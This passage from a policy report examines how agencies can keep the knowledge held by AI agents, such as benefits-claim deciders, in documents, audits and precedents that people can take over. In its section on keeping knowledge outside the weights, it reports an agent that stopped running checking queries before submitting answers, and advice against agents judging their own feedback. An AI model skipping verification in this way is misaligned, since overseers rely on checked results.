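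Real benefits have many more conditions. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language of the same name for writing legal rules as code. Its designers used it to write the entire calculation of French family benefits in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law, and used the program to run an online simulator. A caseworker could use such a simulator without knowing the language. The source file for the same benefits in OpenFisca, an open-source system for tax and benefit rules, is 365 lines of Python. Catala's version is longer partly because it includes the law, which lets a successor check each piece of code against the provision behind it. *DueList* (2026), a paper on automated reasoning software, drew some of its test problems from Catala programs for French family and housing benefits, so at least researchers are still working with such code.

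Someone has to maintain these programs as the law changes. French legislators have amended family benefits regularly for almost a century, and in 2015 they cut the amount for wealthier households. After each change, a programmer must update the code and keep the old version for older claims. If the legal text and the reasons aren't recorded beside the code, a successor may find it nearly as hard to interpret as the undocumented rules in old government software.

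Terms that call for judgement are known to be hard to write as code. Suppose the office may accept a late claim if the claimant had "good cause". A programmer can list illness and bereavement, but eventually a claimant will have a good reason that isn't on the list. The program could prompt a person or a model for a yes or no, which preserves discretion but leaves the reasoning out of the code. Or the programmer could substitute a fixed test, such as at least seven days in hospital, which is easy to compute but may be stricter than the law. Even the bonus rule needs some judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a gift voucher is a bonus. Executable rules therefore preserve the conditions and arithmetic, but the office still needs a written list of how it has decided doubtful cases.

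### Finding the rules nobody wrote down

An office can only store the rules it knows it has. To find what the bank's documents lacked, Stoianov and colleagues had a model split 2,760 replies by human operators into 8,680 factual claims and look for each claim in the documents and customer records available to the agent. Even after a round of revisions, the model found full support for only 74.8% of the claims. About half of the rest concerned missing or incomplete customer data. Roughly 1,060 claims, or one in eight of the total, depended on a general rule or a way of handling customers that the model could not find in the documents. Some of these were false alarms, since only 66% of the gaps it flagged in a check of 100 examples were real.

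For each real gap, an editor looked for the rule in other company documents. If nobody had written it down, the editor asked the responsible team and added it. One added rule was that a promotion's status updates within 96 hours. The editing took an estimated five days, which is a short time if it saves new staff from discovering hundreds of such rules one customer at a time.

The benefits office could run the same check on its agents' letters. The statement "We count such a bonus as regular income" would have no source in the policy files, so an editor would ask the head of claims policy whether it was right and record the answer. The check would find only the unwritten rules that the agents mention in their letters.

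In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025), an agent asked staff for missing knowledge as part of daily work. A runbook lists the steps for diagnosing and fixing a known type of incident. The study covered 232 incident tickets over 17 weeks at Amazon Web Services, where a team of eight engineers took turns being on call for an online data service. When a ticket arrived, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 searched the runbook, checked the logs and suggested what to do, and an engineer fixed the problem. In the second phase, after each ticket closed, another agent compared the first agent's assessment with what the engineer had done, treated the difference as a gap in the runbook, and asked the engineer to add the missing step. People reviewed every edit to the runbook.

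The runbook grew from 57 files and about 61,000 words to 80 files and about 82,000 words, but it grew faster before the gap reviews began. According to the weekly tables, engineers made 28 changes for 77 tickets in the first phase and 21 for 155 tickets in the second. The rate may have fallen because fewer gaps remained, or because twice as many tickets left less time for writing. D'Antonio and Xie accept that their figures don't prove the system led to more or better updates. The time to resolve a ticket fell during the first phase but was erratic in the second, and there was no comparison team. The study is reasonable evidence that a team can fit this process into its normal work, but not that the agent's requests improved the runbook.

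Its design is still a good model for an agency that may later want the work back. D'Antonio and Xie recommend that operators have access to every action the agent can take, and that the runbook be able to describe those actions. They also advise against letting the agent read its own feedback directly, because its reasoning can lead it to accept bad solutions. Human review caught at least one bad edit, a step for checking a log file that did not exist.

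However, the process depends on people who still do the work. When a faulty internal library caused an incident that the runbook didn't cover, the agent retrieved a page that was little help. The engineer solved the problem by intuition and wrote a new page afterwards. In an office where agents decide every claim, nobody would have that intuition. The office could keep a few caseworkers deciding a sample of claims by hand, partly so that someone can answer the agents' questions.

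### Agents that keep learning

Some agents keep learning after an organisation starts using them. If the office retrained its model every month on claims that supervisors had corrected, the agents might improve, but what they learned would be stored in the weights. Suppose supervisors corrected 200 bonus claims in April and the May version treated bonuses differently. No document would state the new practice, and comparing the two versions would show only a very large number of small changes in the weights. If the vendor then withdrew the model, the office would still have the 200 corrected claims but would have to work out again what the model had learned from them.

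An agent can instead learn by writing notes. In a banking test, Tablan and colleagues had the agent write one rule after each task, in the form "when this happens, do that", and let it search these rules in later tasks. When the agent failed, they gave it the right sequence of actions. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%, and Mistral Large's rose to 2.6 times its original rate, with no change to the weights. In the benefits office, the April corrections could become a single dated sentence about bonuses that a new caseworker could read. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, but they have released their data and test software.

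Notes are also easy to undo. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that writes down the techniques it discovers, and deleting a note removes the skill. But the paper also cautions that a false belief can become entrenched once the agent writes it down. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, warns that as these stores grow, outdated and poor entries accumulate and increasingly dominate the search results.

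Some memory systems deal with this by cleaning up their notes automatically. The system Tablan and colleagues used merges duplicates, deletes notes that are no longer useful and derives new notes from groups of old ones. No person checked these changes in their experiments. A benefits office would need to keep the deleted versions for appeals. It should also have an official approve each new rule, because otherwise the agents would in effect be making policy.

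*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a checkpoint where an official could do this. The system accepts a change to an agent's written skills only if it fixes the failures that prompted it and doesn't make the agent worse on a separate set of tasks. It raised Claude Opus 5's success rate on a simulated retail service from 72.4% to 87.9%. The system also keeps a short list of the current task's goals, marking each as pending, done or blocked, with the evidence. A goal counts as done only if a tool's result, not just the model's output, confirms it. A list like this for each of the 6,000 open claims would give new staff much of what they need to know about a case's state.

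### Testing the files on another model and on new staff

The office can test whether its files are sufficient before it has to rely on them. It can give the files to a different model in one test and to people who have never done the job in another.

Suppose the office picks 1,000 closed claims, removes the outcomes and has models decide them again. The files consist of the standing instructions, the policy documents, the approved notes and the executable rules. These are the invented results:

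| Who decides | Agreement with the original decisions |
|---|---|
| Original model with the files | 94% |
| Another model with the files | 88% |
| Another model without the files | 70% |

The original model reaches 94% rather than 100% because models can give different answers to the same claim on different runs, so 94% is a realistic ceiling. Without the files, the other model agrees on 70% of the claims, using only its general knowledge and the claimants' papers. The files raise this to 88%, closing three-quarters of the 24-point gap. The remaining 6 points are about 60 claims in 1,000, and at least some of them probably depend on a practice that exists only in the original model's weights. Staff should read those claims first and write down any rule they find.

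The run without the files is essential because an office that saw only the 88% might conclude that its files contained nearly everything, even though the other model could decide most of the claims without them. The 70% score without the files may not reflect much knowledge either. If the office grants 70% of claims, a model that granted every claim would get the same score.

Published research has mostly used the first kind of test. In Tablan and colleagues' study, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each read notes the other had written. With the notes, Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 points and Claude's by 6.6. The runs without notes already included all the policy documents, so the notes added something the documents didn't provide. But the models were tested on the same 97 tasks the notes came from, which is a weaker test than using new claims.

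Other studies found that written instructions and notes lose some of their value when the model changes. *SkillAdam* (2026) refined instructions with GPT-5.5 and gave them word for word to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, which kept 81.3% of the original score on average. Some of the loss may be due to the smaller model being weaker. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better with another model's notes than with none, but best with their own. This suggests that notes contain shortcuts suited to the model that wrote them, which might help a person even less than they help another model.

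How useful notes are also depends on which models wrote them and for what task. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% accuracy with written skills drawn from several models' work, compared with 36.0–59.4% for skills from a single model. An office could therefore have two or three different models work through old claims before it finalises its notes. The same paper found that moving a skill for reading PDF files from one professional role to another lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that notes from one set of questions did not reliably help with another. So notes that agents wrote while processing applications may be of little use to the staff who handle appeals.

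Files can pass the first test and still be inadequate for staff, because models share general knowledge that a newcomer may lack. Suppose the files tell the agents to "average irregular wages in the usual way". Both models have probably learned the usual way from public benefits guides, so they agree, and the test doesn't reveal that the instruction is incomplete. A new caseworker may not know how many months to average. Models can also read 400 pages of notes for every claim, which no caseworker could do.

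If a newcomer would agree with 50% of the agents' decisions without the files, and the files helped her as much as they helped the other model, she would agree with 68% and still decide almost a third of claims differently. She might gain more than 18 points because she has more to learn, or fewer because she cannot absorb so much text, and only the second test can show which.

For that test, the office could give eight people who have never decided a claim the files and 50 closed claims each. They would work without help from the agents or experienced colleagues, and write down every question they wanted to ask. The questions may be more useful than the scores, since each one points to something the files should explain. An experienced official should review the claims on which a newcomer and the agents disagree, because the newcomer will sometimes be right. The office should run the test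 while the agents are still running, so that it can rerun puzzling claims through them. A good score on closed claims would not show how newcomers would cope with a live caseload, and some parts of the job may be impossible to teach through written instructions.

None of these studies ran the second test. D'Antonio and Xie came closest. They reported that new team members learned procedures faster from the agent's suggestions and the updated runbook, but they did not measure this.

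### What it costs to keep knowledge outside the weights

In one study, an AI agent that kept what it learned in text performed almost as well as one that also updated its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks, such as fixing code and correcting database queries. The model succeeded on 28.8% of attempts without any learning, 37.0% at best with weight updates alone, and 49.4% with past attempts included in the prompt. Doing both raised this to 51.6%, about 2 points more than using the prompt alone.

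The text in this experiment was the raw record of earlier attempts, which a person would find much harder to use than edited notes. It also made the agent more likely to submit answers on the database tasks without running a query to check them. Adding weight updates restored much of the checking. In a benefits office, an agent that remembers similar claims might likewise stop looking up the claimant's earnings. The office could prevent this without any training by having the software block a decision until the agent has queried the earnings database.

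Results over longer periods are less favourable to text. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained and tested another small model, Qwen3-8B, on a series of changing tasks. Methods that rewrote a prompt or playbook learned each new task quickly but often did worse on others. In a test of learning facts that had changed on Wikipedia, one such method learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Some methods that update the weights accumulated knowledge more steadily across different subjects, but one of them did worse on the Wikipedia test, where its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The prompt methods had trouble partly because each round of learning edited the text left by the last. An office could avoid this by keeping separate, dated files for separate rules.

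Stoianov and colleagues' results suggest that rules can stay in text while training teaches a model to use them. With an optimised prompt but no extra training, the mid-sized model Qwen3.6-27B gave answers with unsupported statements or broken rules 58.6% of the time. After training, it did so 8.6% of the time. The training mainly rewarded the model for relying on the evidence it had retrieved, and the bank's rules stayed in the files. In a live trial, GPT-5.5, which had no training on the bank's conversations, closed 85.2% of them without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. An agency that can use a strong general model may therefore lose little by keeping its rules in text, and one that must run a smaller model can train it to use the files well.

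Such training can still put some of an agency's practice into the weights, because the examples come from its own past cases. The office can check for this by changing a rule in the files of a test system, for example by requiring four years of bonuses instead of three. If the agents still count bonuses after three years, they are not getting the rule from the files.

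## Audits of algorithm registers and federal AI inventories

The benefits office could keep its rules in text and test them on newcomers, but real agencies may document their AI much less carefully. The easiest evidence to check is the algorithm register, a government's published list of the algorithms or AI systems it uses, with a description of each. US agencies call theirs AI use case inventories.

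### Who must file and what an entry contains

In the United States, the Advancing American AI Act and OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 require agencies to list their AI uses every year, including systems they bought as well as those they built. The Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community don't have to file, and other agencies may leave out national security systems and most basic research. OMB's form has up to 23 fields for an ordinary use, including the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor and the data used to train or test it. The form has nine more questions for deployed high-impact uses, on topics such as testing and appeals.

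Agencies can report 20 common uses collectively, such as writing first drafts, searching agency information and sorting help-desk tickets, unless the use is high-impact. If the invented office had used AI just to draft routine letters for its caseworkers, its inventory might show only that someone there drafts documents with AI. Agencies may also remove the identification number from the public version and replace the contact's email address with a general one.

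An agency must list a retired system in one more annual inventory and can then drop it. Staff who took over a function in 2026 might find nothing about the old system in the 2028 inventory. They would need an older edition, if the agency still has it online. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* page, for example, still offers the 2024 files beside those for 2025.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for describing tools that support public decisions. Central government departments must use it, and the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages other public bodies to do so. Organisations using the template can withhold details if publishing them would, for example, harm law enforcement or help people game a process.

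The Dutch national register covers high-risk AI systems and other "impactful" algorithms. The number of entries varies a lot between ministries. The economic affairs ministry's organisations had 19 in August 2025, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament. The Ministerie van Algemene Zaken's *Brief van de Minister-President, Minister van Algemene Zaken* (2025) reported in July that the prime minister's ministry had one.

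The EU's AI Act will add a database of high-risk systems. Providers must register each system, and public authorities must register their use of it. An authority's entry will link to the provider's and summarise the authority's impact assessments. Registration is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed most of these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, so there is little to audit yet.

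| Register | Who files | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Agencies outside defence and intelligence | 3,611 for 2025 |
| UK ATRS | Central government departments, others by choice | 125 to 136 |
| Dutch national register | Ministries and other public bodies | 675 at the start of 2025, more since |
| EU database | Providers and public authorities using high-risk AI | Main duty not yet in force |

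The lower UK figure comes from *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* and the higher one from Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an undated collection covering 73 public bodies. The US total is much larger partly because it includes plans, pilots and retired systems. Retired systems make up about 9% of the US total.

None of these counts shows what share of the systems in use a register covers, because nobody has a complete list of those systems. The UK government met its target of publishing a record for every eligible tool in its departments by the end of 2025. But the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excluded their associated public bodies.

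### An entry from the National Archives

The National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* includes a pilot at the National Personnel Records Center, whose staff handle requests for veterans' and personnel records. The web page has four fields for each use case.

| Field | Content of the entry | Value to returning staff |
|---|---|---|
| Name | An AI interface for "CGR documents", apparently a misprint for CRG | Slight |
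| Description | Finds answers in the Case Reference Guide (CRG) for staff who process requests | Identifies the manual they would need |
| Status | Pilot in progress | Suggests that staff can still work without it |
| Techniques | An AI tool that speeds up searches of the guide and shortens training | Slight, since it names no model or vendor |

This entry helps with only two of the six things returning staff need, the rules in force and the working procedures, and only because it names the guide that presumably contains them. It gives no link to the guide and no version date. It contains nothing on open requests, the reasons for past decisions or where the data is. The remark about training is indirectly relevant to know-how, since new employees who learn the job with this tool may need more time to do it without one.

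OMB's longer form would add the vendor, the system's name and its outputs, which could help staff locate the data. But no field on the form covers where an agency keeps its rules or open cases.

The missing details matter little here because people still process the requests and could open the guide themselves. But an equally short entry for the benefits agents, such as "decides claims, deployed, language model with database access", would be almost useless to staff facing 6,000 open claims.

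### What auditors found in US inventories

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories of 20 agencies and found that only five gave comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

The 2025 inventories are much longer but still have large gaps. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk-management information, counting answers such as "in process" as missing. Most entries, high-impact or not, omitted whether contractors or agency staff had developed the system, which a successor would need to know before asking anyone for its logs. Some agencies also omitted the identification numbers that let a reader follow a system from year to year, even if its name changes.

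The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the department had published less about its safeguards than in 2024. She acknowledged that it might still be applying the same safeguards.

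The most detailed audit is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examined the IRS's internal inventory as of June 2025. The inventory listed 126 active AI uses, up from 10 in August 2022. The public list omitted more than half of these, because 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt as research.

GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries, some of which may have been for inactive uses. More than a quarter of uses had no stated benefit, nearly 10% had no status or stage of development, and at least 10% of entries did not list all the business units involved. One entry combined three uses of a system that selects tax returns to audit. The IRS had built the system for research and then extended it to two other units. When a function is handed back to people, omitting a business unit is more serious than omitting a benefit, because whoever takes over may not learn that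 another office depends on the system.

The IRS inventory also initially omitted the AI that the contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, and IRS officials said they had not known ID.me was using AI. Several tools that help investigators build criminal cases were missing as well. Procurement staff had run some keyword searches but had not reviewed all of the agency's contracts for other AI, and an official said thousands of contract documents remained unexamined.

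Staff cuts led the IRS to suspend quality reviews of its AI inventory entries in early 2025, and by May it was accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. But an agency may automate more work because it is short of staff and then have nobody left to document the automation, which could make the work harder to hand back to people.

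A separate audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory only in March 2026. Officials could not determine why SBA had not published earlier ones, and cited a lack of documentation and turnover among the responsible staff. SBA had paused all its AI use a year earlier to review compliance with new executive orders, before it had published any list of the AI it used.

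### Registers in other countries

The evidence on other countries' registers is thinner. The Dutch parliament has passed several motions about slow progress in filling the national register, and ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The motions show dissatisfaction but not how many systems are missing.

Australian government agencies must publish a statement on their AI use rather than a register. A year after the statements became mandatory, University of Sydney researchers reported that many were hard to find or uninformative (summarised in ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

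### How many entries are agents

In the 2025 inventory, almost 10% of roughly 100 AI uses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were agentic. Those agentic uses made up about a third of the total at its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, according to FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses*. That implies about 30 agentic uses across the department, or around 7% of the 447 AI uses it reported.

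The CDC's main example is a "deep research" tool that reviews literature, data and policy on a topic, a task that often takes staff three or four hours. The CDC advises state and local health authorities to use such tools where an expert can check the result, and to avoid them where the work needs professional judgement. If the tool disappeared, researchers would have to do the reading themselves, but they would have no open cases to recover. A count of agentic uses is therefore a poor measure of how much work an agency would have to take back, because the work of one agent that decides benefit claims could be harder to hand back to people than the work of all 30.

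### How the high-impact label affects documentation

Under M-25-21, an AI use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's rights or access to services. Some uses, including screening job applicants, are presumed high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting why the use doesn't fit the definition. It then doesn't have to answer the nine extra inventory questions or follow the minimum risk practices for that use.

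Agencies have applied the test inconsistently. FedScoop counted 110 uses that agencies had presumed high-impact but then determined were not. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their high-risk designation, mostly because agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one listed it as high-impact and therefore had to answer the extra questions. The prisoners' interests are presumably the same in both entries.

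In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, explained how it would apply the test. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) lists four uses that OPM considers generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analysing completed hiring as a whole. Each agency still makes its own determination.

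An AI tool might find and summarise the passages in a résumé that are relevant to the required experience. This use is generally not high-impact if an official reads the whole application, reaches her own conclusion and justifies it from the documents. It is high-impact if she approves the summary without checking it, even though she signed the decision. For recommendations to reject applicants, the memo also requires the file to contain her independent conclusion and a rationale that cites the application material.

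An agency that follows this advice properly would have a less detailed inventory entry but better case files. A new hiring official could read why her predecessor rejected an applicant, which she could not learn from answers to the nine high-impact questions. The danger is that an agency claims the exemption although its officials don't read the applications. Officials with hundreds of applications have a strong incentive to simply approve the summaries, and the public inventory would not show whether they had done so.

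OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any AI in hiring as high-impact, Federal News Network reported. Gabe Menchaca, a former OMB official, welcomed the clarification but expected résumé screening to be the hardest part, because agencies already struggle to involve subject-matter experts. Those experts' written reasons are also the records a successor would most want to keep.

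### What registers are designed to do

A defender of registers could object that judging them by the needs of returning staff is unfair, because governments built them for the public. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* describes the UK standard's aim as openness about how algorithmic tools support decisions. When the service evaluated the records in March 2026, it looked at public understanding and trust, according to its *Working in the open*. The Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) helps its organisations write entries in plain language, at level B1. A desk manual for caseworkers would be far too long and technical for this purpose, and publishing it could help people cheat.

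This is a fair defence of short entries. Registers also have some value for handing work back to people, because an agency cannot plan to take over from a system it doesn't know it has. The IRS could not have prepared for the loss of ID.me's AI while its officials were unaware of it. But a register is useful for this only if it is reasonably complete, so the omissions GAO found do more damage than the thin descriptions. Agencies could also add an internal field for the location of the current manual and the name of someone who can do the work by hand. That would take a few minutes per entry, and the public version could leave it out.

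### Files that agencies keep internally

An agency with a poor register entry may still keep good files. IRS policy requires teams to document a system's model type, inputs, outputs and data before it goes into operation, but little of this has to be made public. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that SBA had an internal inventory in 2024 but never released it. The technical documentation required by the EU's AI Act is also much longer than a register entry. Conversely, a communications team may write a good entry for an agency whose standing instructions are years out of date.

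Auditors can learn more by examining the systems themselves. In 2022 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national audit office, tested nine government algorithms on governance, data, privacy, IT management and ethics. Three met its standards. Nine algorithms are too few to generalize to the whole government, and the audit did not test whether staff could do the work without them. To test this, auditors would have to ask for the manual, the old versions of the rules and a sample of open cases, and have someone new to the job try to use them to continue the work.

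## Studies of published decisions and agency precedent

An agency whose register entry is one line long may still have thousands of past decisions on file, and new staff can learn much about its practice from them. Each decision gives the reasons that connect the facts of one claim to its outcome. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) describes the legal process as gradually narrowing the space in which a breach of the law could lie, through failed claims as well as successful ones. In the benefits office, staff could learn from refusals which bonuses count as income, and from grants which don't.

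Old decisions show what the office did, but later staff have to follow only those that are precedent. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2023), a decision is precedential if the officials who decide an agency's cases must follow its holding until the agency overrules it. The holding is the point of law that the decision had to settle to reach its result. An official may depart from it if the new case is distinguishable, meaning that its facts differ in a way that matters.

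### Decisions that bind and decisions that don't

The Board of Immigration Appeals, a Justice Department body that hears appeals from immigration judges, designates a small fraction of its decisions as precedents, which bind all immigration judges and Department of Homeland Security immigration officers. The Social Security Administration publishes Social Security Rulings, which draw on its own decisions, court judgments and legal opinions. Each ruling sets out a policy in general terms and binds the whole agency. A newcomer to either agency can therefore start from a fairly short list of texts.

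The Board of Veterans' Appeals posts tens of thousands of decisions on disputed veterans' benefits online each year, but none is a precedent. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Rule 1303. Nonprecedential nature of Board decisions*, each is "binding only with regard to the specific case decided", though a judge may consider earlier decisions that reasonably relate to the case. In *Lynch v. Gober* (1997), a veteran argued that the Board had acted arbitrarily by departing from a pattern in its decisions. According to Veterans Disability Info, the court rejected the argument because it would give precedential value to decisions that have none. Casemine's *Criteria governing disposition of appeals* (2016) lists statutes, the department's regulations and the precedent opinions of its General Counsel as binding on the Board, but does not list the department's manuals.

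A new veterans' judge could therefore lawfully ignore almost everything her predecessors wrote. The archive is good evidence of how they decided cases, but their practice continues only if she chooses to follow it.

### What agencies have to publish

The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to post their final opinions and orders online, along with staff manuals and instructions that affect the public. An agency generally may not rely on a decision as precedent against a private party unless it has indexed and posted that decision. This rule could matter when AI agents look up similar closed claims before deciding a new one. If the benefits office's agents refused a claim because it resembled three unposted refusals, the claimant could argue that the office had used those refusals as precedent. The office might reply that an example in a prompt guides the model but doesn't bind it.

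A newcomer can't tell from posted decisions alone which of them matter. The Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent agency that advises on government procedure, recommended in December 2022 that agencies index their precedents by topic, summarise them and mark those they have overruled or modified. It also advised agencies to update their manuals when a precedent changes policy, and to explain why when they abandon a precedent. It said agencies that treat only some decisions as precedents should consider choosing those that answer a new question, clear up confusion or resolve a conflict between earlier decisions.

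An agency that followed this advice would leave its successors a usable guide to its case law. But the advice is voluntary and mostly concerns decisions on appeal. Officials who first hear a case rarely issue precedents. The benefits office's letters are first decisions, so its practice on bonuses might never appear in a precedent unless a claimant appealed.

### A new claim and three old ones

Suppose a new caseworker at the invented office receives claim D. The claimant earns $1,950 a month, and her employer paid her a $1,200 bonus in two of the last three years. The income limit is $2,000. If the bonus counts, it adds $100 a month and takes her over the limit. The caseworker finds three earlier decisions by the agents:

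| Claim | Monthly wages | Bonus | Outcome | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,950 | $1,200 in each of the last three years | Refused | Bonus is regular income, total $2,050 |
| B | $1,950 | $1,200 for the first time this year | Granted | None |
| C | $1,900 | $900 in two of the last three years | Granted | None |

Claim A establishes that a bonus counts after three years. The decision on Claim B gives no reasons, but its outcome shows that the agents didn't count the claimant's bonus, which would have put her over the limit. Either they don't count a first bonus or they overlooked hers.

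Claim C has the same two years of bonuses as claim D, but it doesn't show whether the agents counted them. The bonus adds only $75 a month, so the claimant's income was under the limit with it ($1,975) or without it ($1,900). The three decisions therefore fit a rule that counts bonuses after two years as well as one that counts them after three. Including the income figure the agents used in the claim C letter would have settled the question.

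A precedent might also settle claim D, depending on its wording. Suppose the office had designated claim A as a precedent. The holding "a bonus paid in each of the last three years is regular income" would leave claim D open, but "a bonus is regular income only if the employer paid it in each of the last three years" would decide it. If nothing settles the claim, the caseworker has to ask the head of claims policy or choose a rule herself. Her decision would be a good candidate for a precedent because it answers a new question.

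### Why grants leave so little text

Claim C's letter gives no reasons because the duty to state them generally covers only denials, and a claimant who has been paid seldom asks why. Published collections are even more selective because they consist largely of appeals, which overrepresent people who lost at first and had the help or persistence to continue. Some appeal decisions also give no reasons. A draft of ACUS's *Precedential Decision Making in Agency Adjudication* (2022) excluded summary decisions without an opinion from use as precedents.

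A successor who learned the job only from such a collection would see mostly hard cases and refusals. She might become too strict, since she would rarely read why a claim succeeded. Agents could write a line of calculation for every grant with very little effort, but the office would have to include this in their standing instructions from the start.

### Differences between officials who apply the same law

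Even with full reasons, a collection of human decisions may record many practices rather than one. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, studied US asylum decisions at four levels:

- 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, on applicants from eleven countries
- 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges
- 126,000 decisions of the Board of Immigration Appeals
- 4,215 decisions of the federal courts of appeals

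"Refugee Roulette" compared officials in the same office who had each handled many applicants of the same nationality. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%.

Clerks assigned the applications at random, so weaker cases are unlikely to explain such a large gap between judges with many cases, though the Miami figures are for the two extremes. GAO's *Asylum* (2016) analysed 595,795 applications completed between fiscal years 1995 and 2014. After controlling for factors such as the judge's experience and whether the applicant had dependents, it estimated that a representative applicant's chance of asylum would differ between judges by 47 percentage points for people who had applied on their own initiative and 57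 points for those who first applied before an immigration judge. GAO could not control for the merits of each case, because the courts' case management system was designed to track workload and didn't record all the details.

Neither study fully answers the question, but they have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion. An earlier GAO analysis, published in 2008, also found large differences in outcomes after controlling for nine factors. The pattern seems to have lasted. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* covers 223,469 decisions by 492 judges in fiscal years 2016 to 2021 and reports that outcomes still varied significantly from judge to judge.

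All these judges worked under the precedents of the Board of Immigration Appeals, so binding precedent leaves room for very different results. Precedent settles points of law, but an asylum case often depends on whether the judge believes the applicant. A benefit claim based on payslips probably leaves less room for judgement, although a term such as "good cause" for a late claim could produce similar differences. A successor who reads old decisions should find out who made them, because an average of two judges with grant rates of 5% and 88% describes neither judge's practice.

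### Quality review at the veterans' board

For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for review by a team of full-time attorneys, who sent the judge a memo if they found a legal error. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the reviewed decisions with the rest, using data on nearly 600,000 cases. Because the selection was random, this is an unusually strong test of whether review makes decisions more reliable. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board.

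The Board also used the reviews to calculate its accuracy rate, which gave it a reason not to look too hard for errors. It reported accuracy of 91–95% for over a decade, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the review team had passed as free of error, the court returned nearly three-quarters of them. That figure covers only appealed decisions, so it isn't an error rate for all the Board's decisions. David Ames, who once ran the review team, co-wrote the study. In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to placate Congress and other overseers with the appearance of accuracy.

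GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) found that the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims had returned about 80% of appealed Board of Veterans' Appeals decisions over three fiscal years, often because the Board had not adequately explained its findings. The reasons for these returns matter most for handing work back to people, because if a court with the full file found an explanation inadequate, a new judge would probably have trouble learning from it too.

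GAO also found that the Board did not assess whether its judges decided consistently, and recommended that it study how to do so. The Board refused, arguing that judges should be independent and that there "will and should be variance" in how they apply the law to individual facts. This is a good argument against pressing judges to agree, but GAO had asked only for a study. Without one, a successor can't tell whether two different outcomes reflect different facts or different judges.

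### Predicting outcomes from the text of decisions

If past decisions largely fixed the next one, a computer trained on them should predict new outcomes well. Most papers that report such success tested something easier. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes a review by Medvedeva and McBride, which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions did so. Many of the others gave the computer the text of the judgment, which includes the verdict.

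Removing the verdict doesn't fully solve the problem. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) explains that a judge usually settles the facts of a case only when reaching the judgment, so nobody has that version of the facts beforehand. The judge also selects and words the facts to support the result. A judge who has rejected a claim may write that the claimant "failed to" prove something, and a computer can learn to associate those words with losing.

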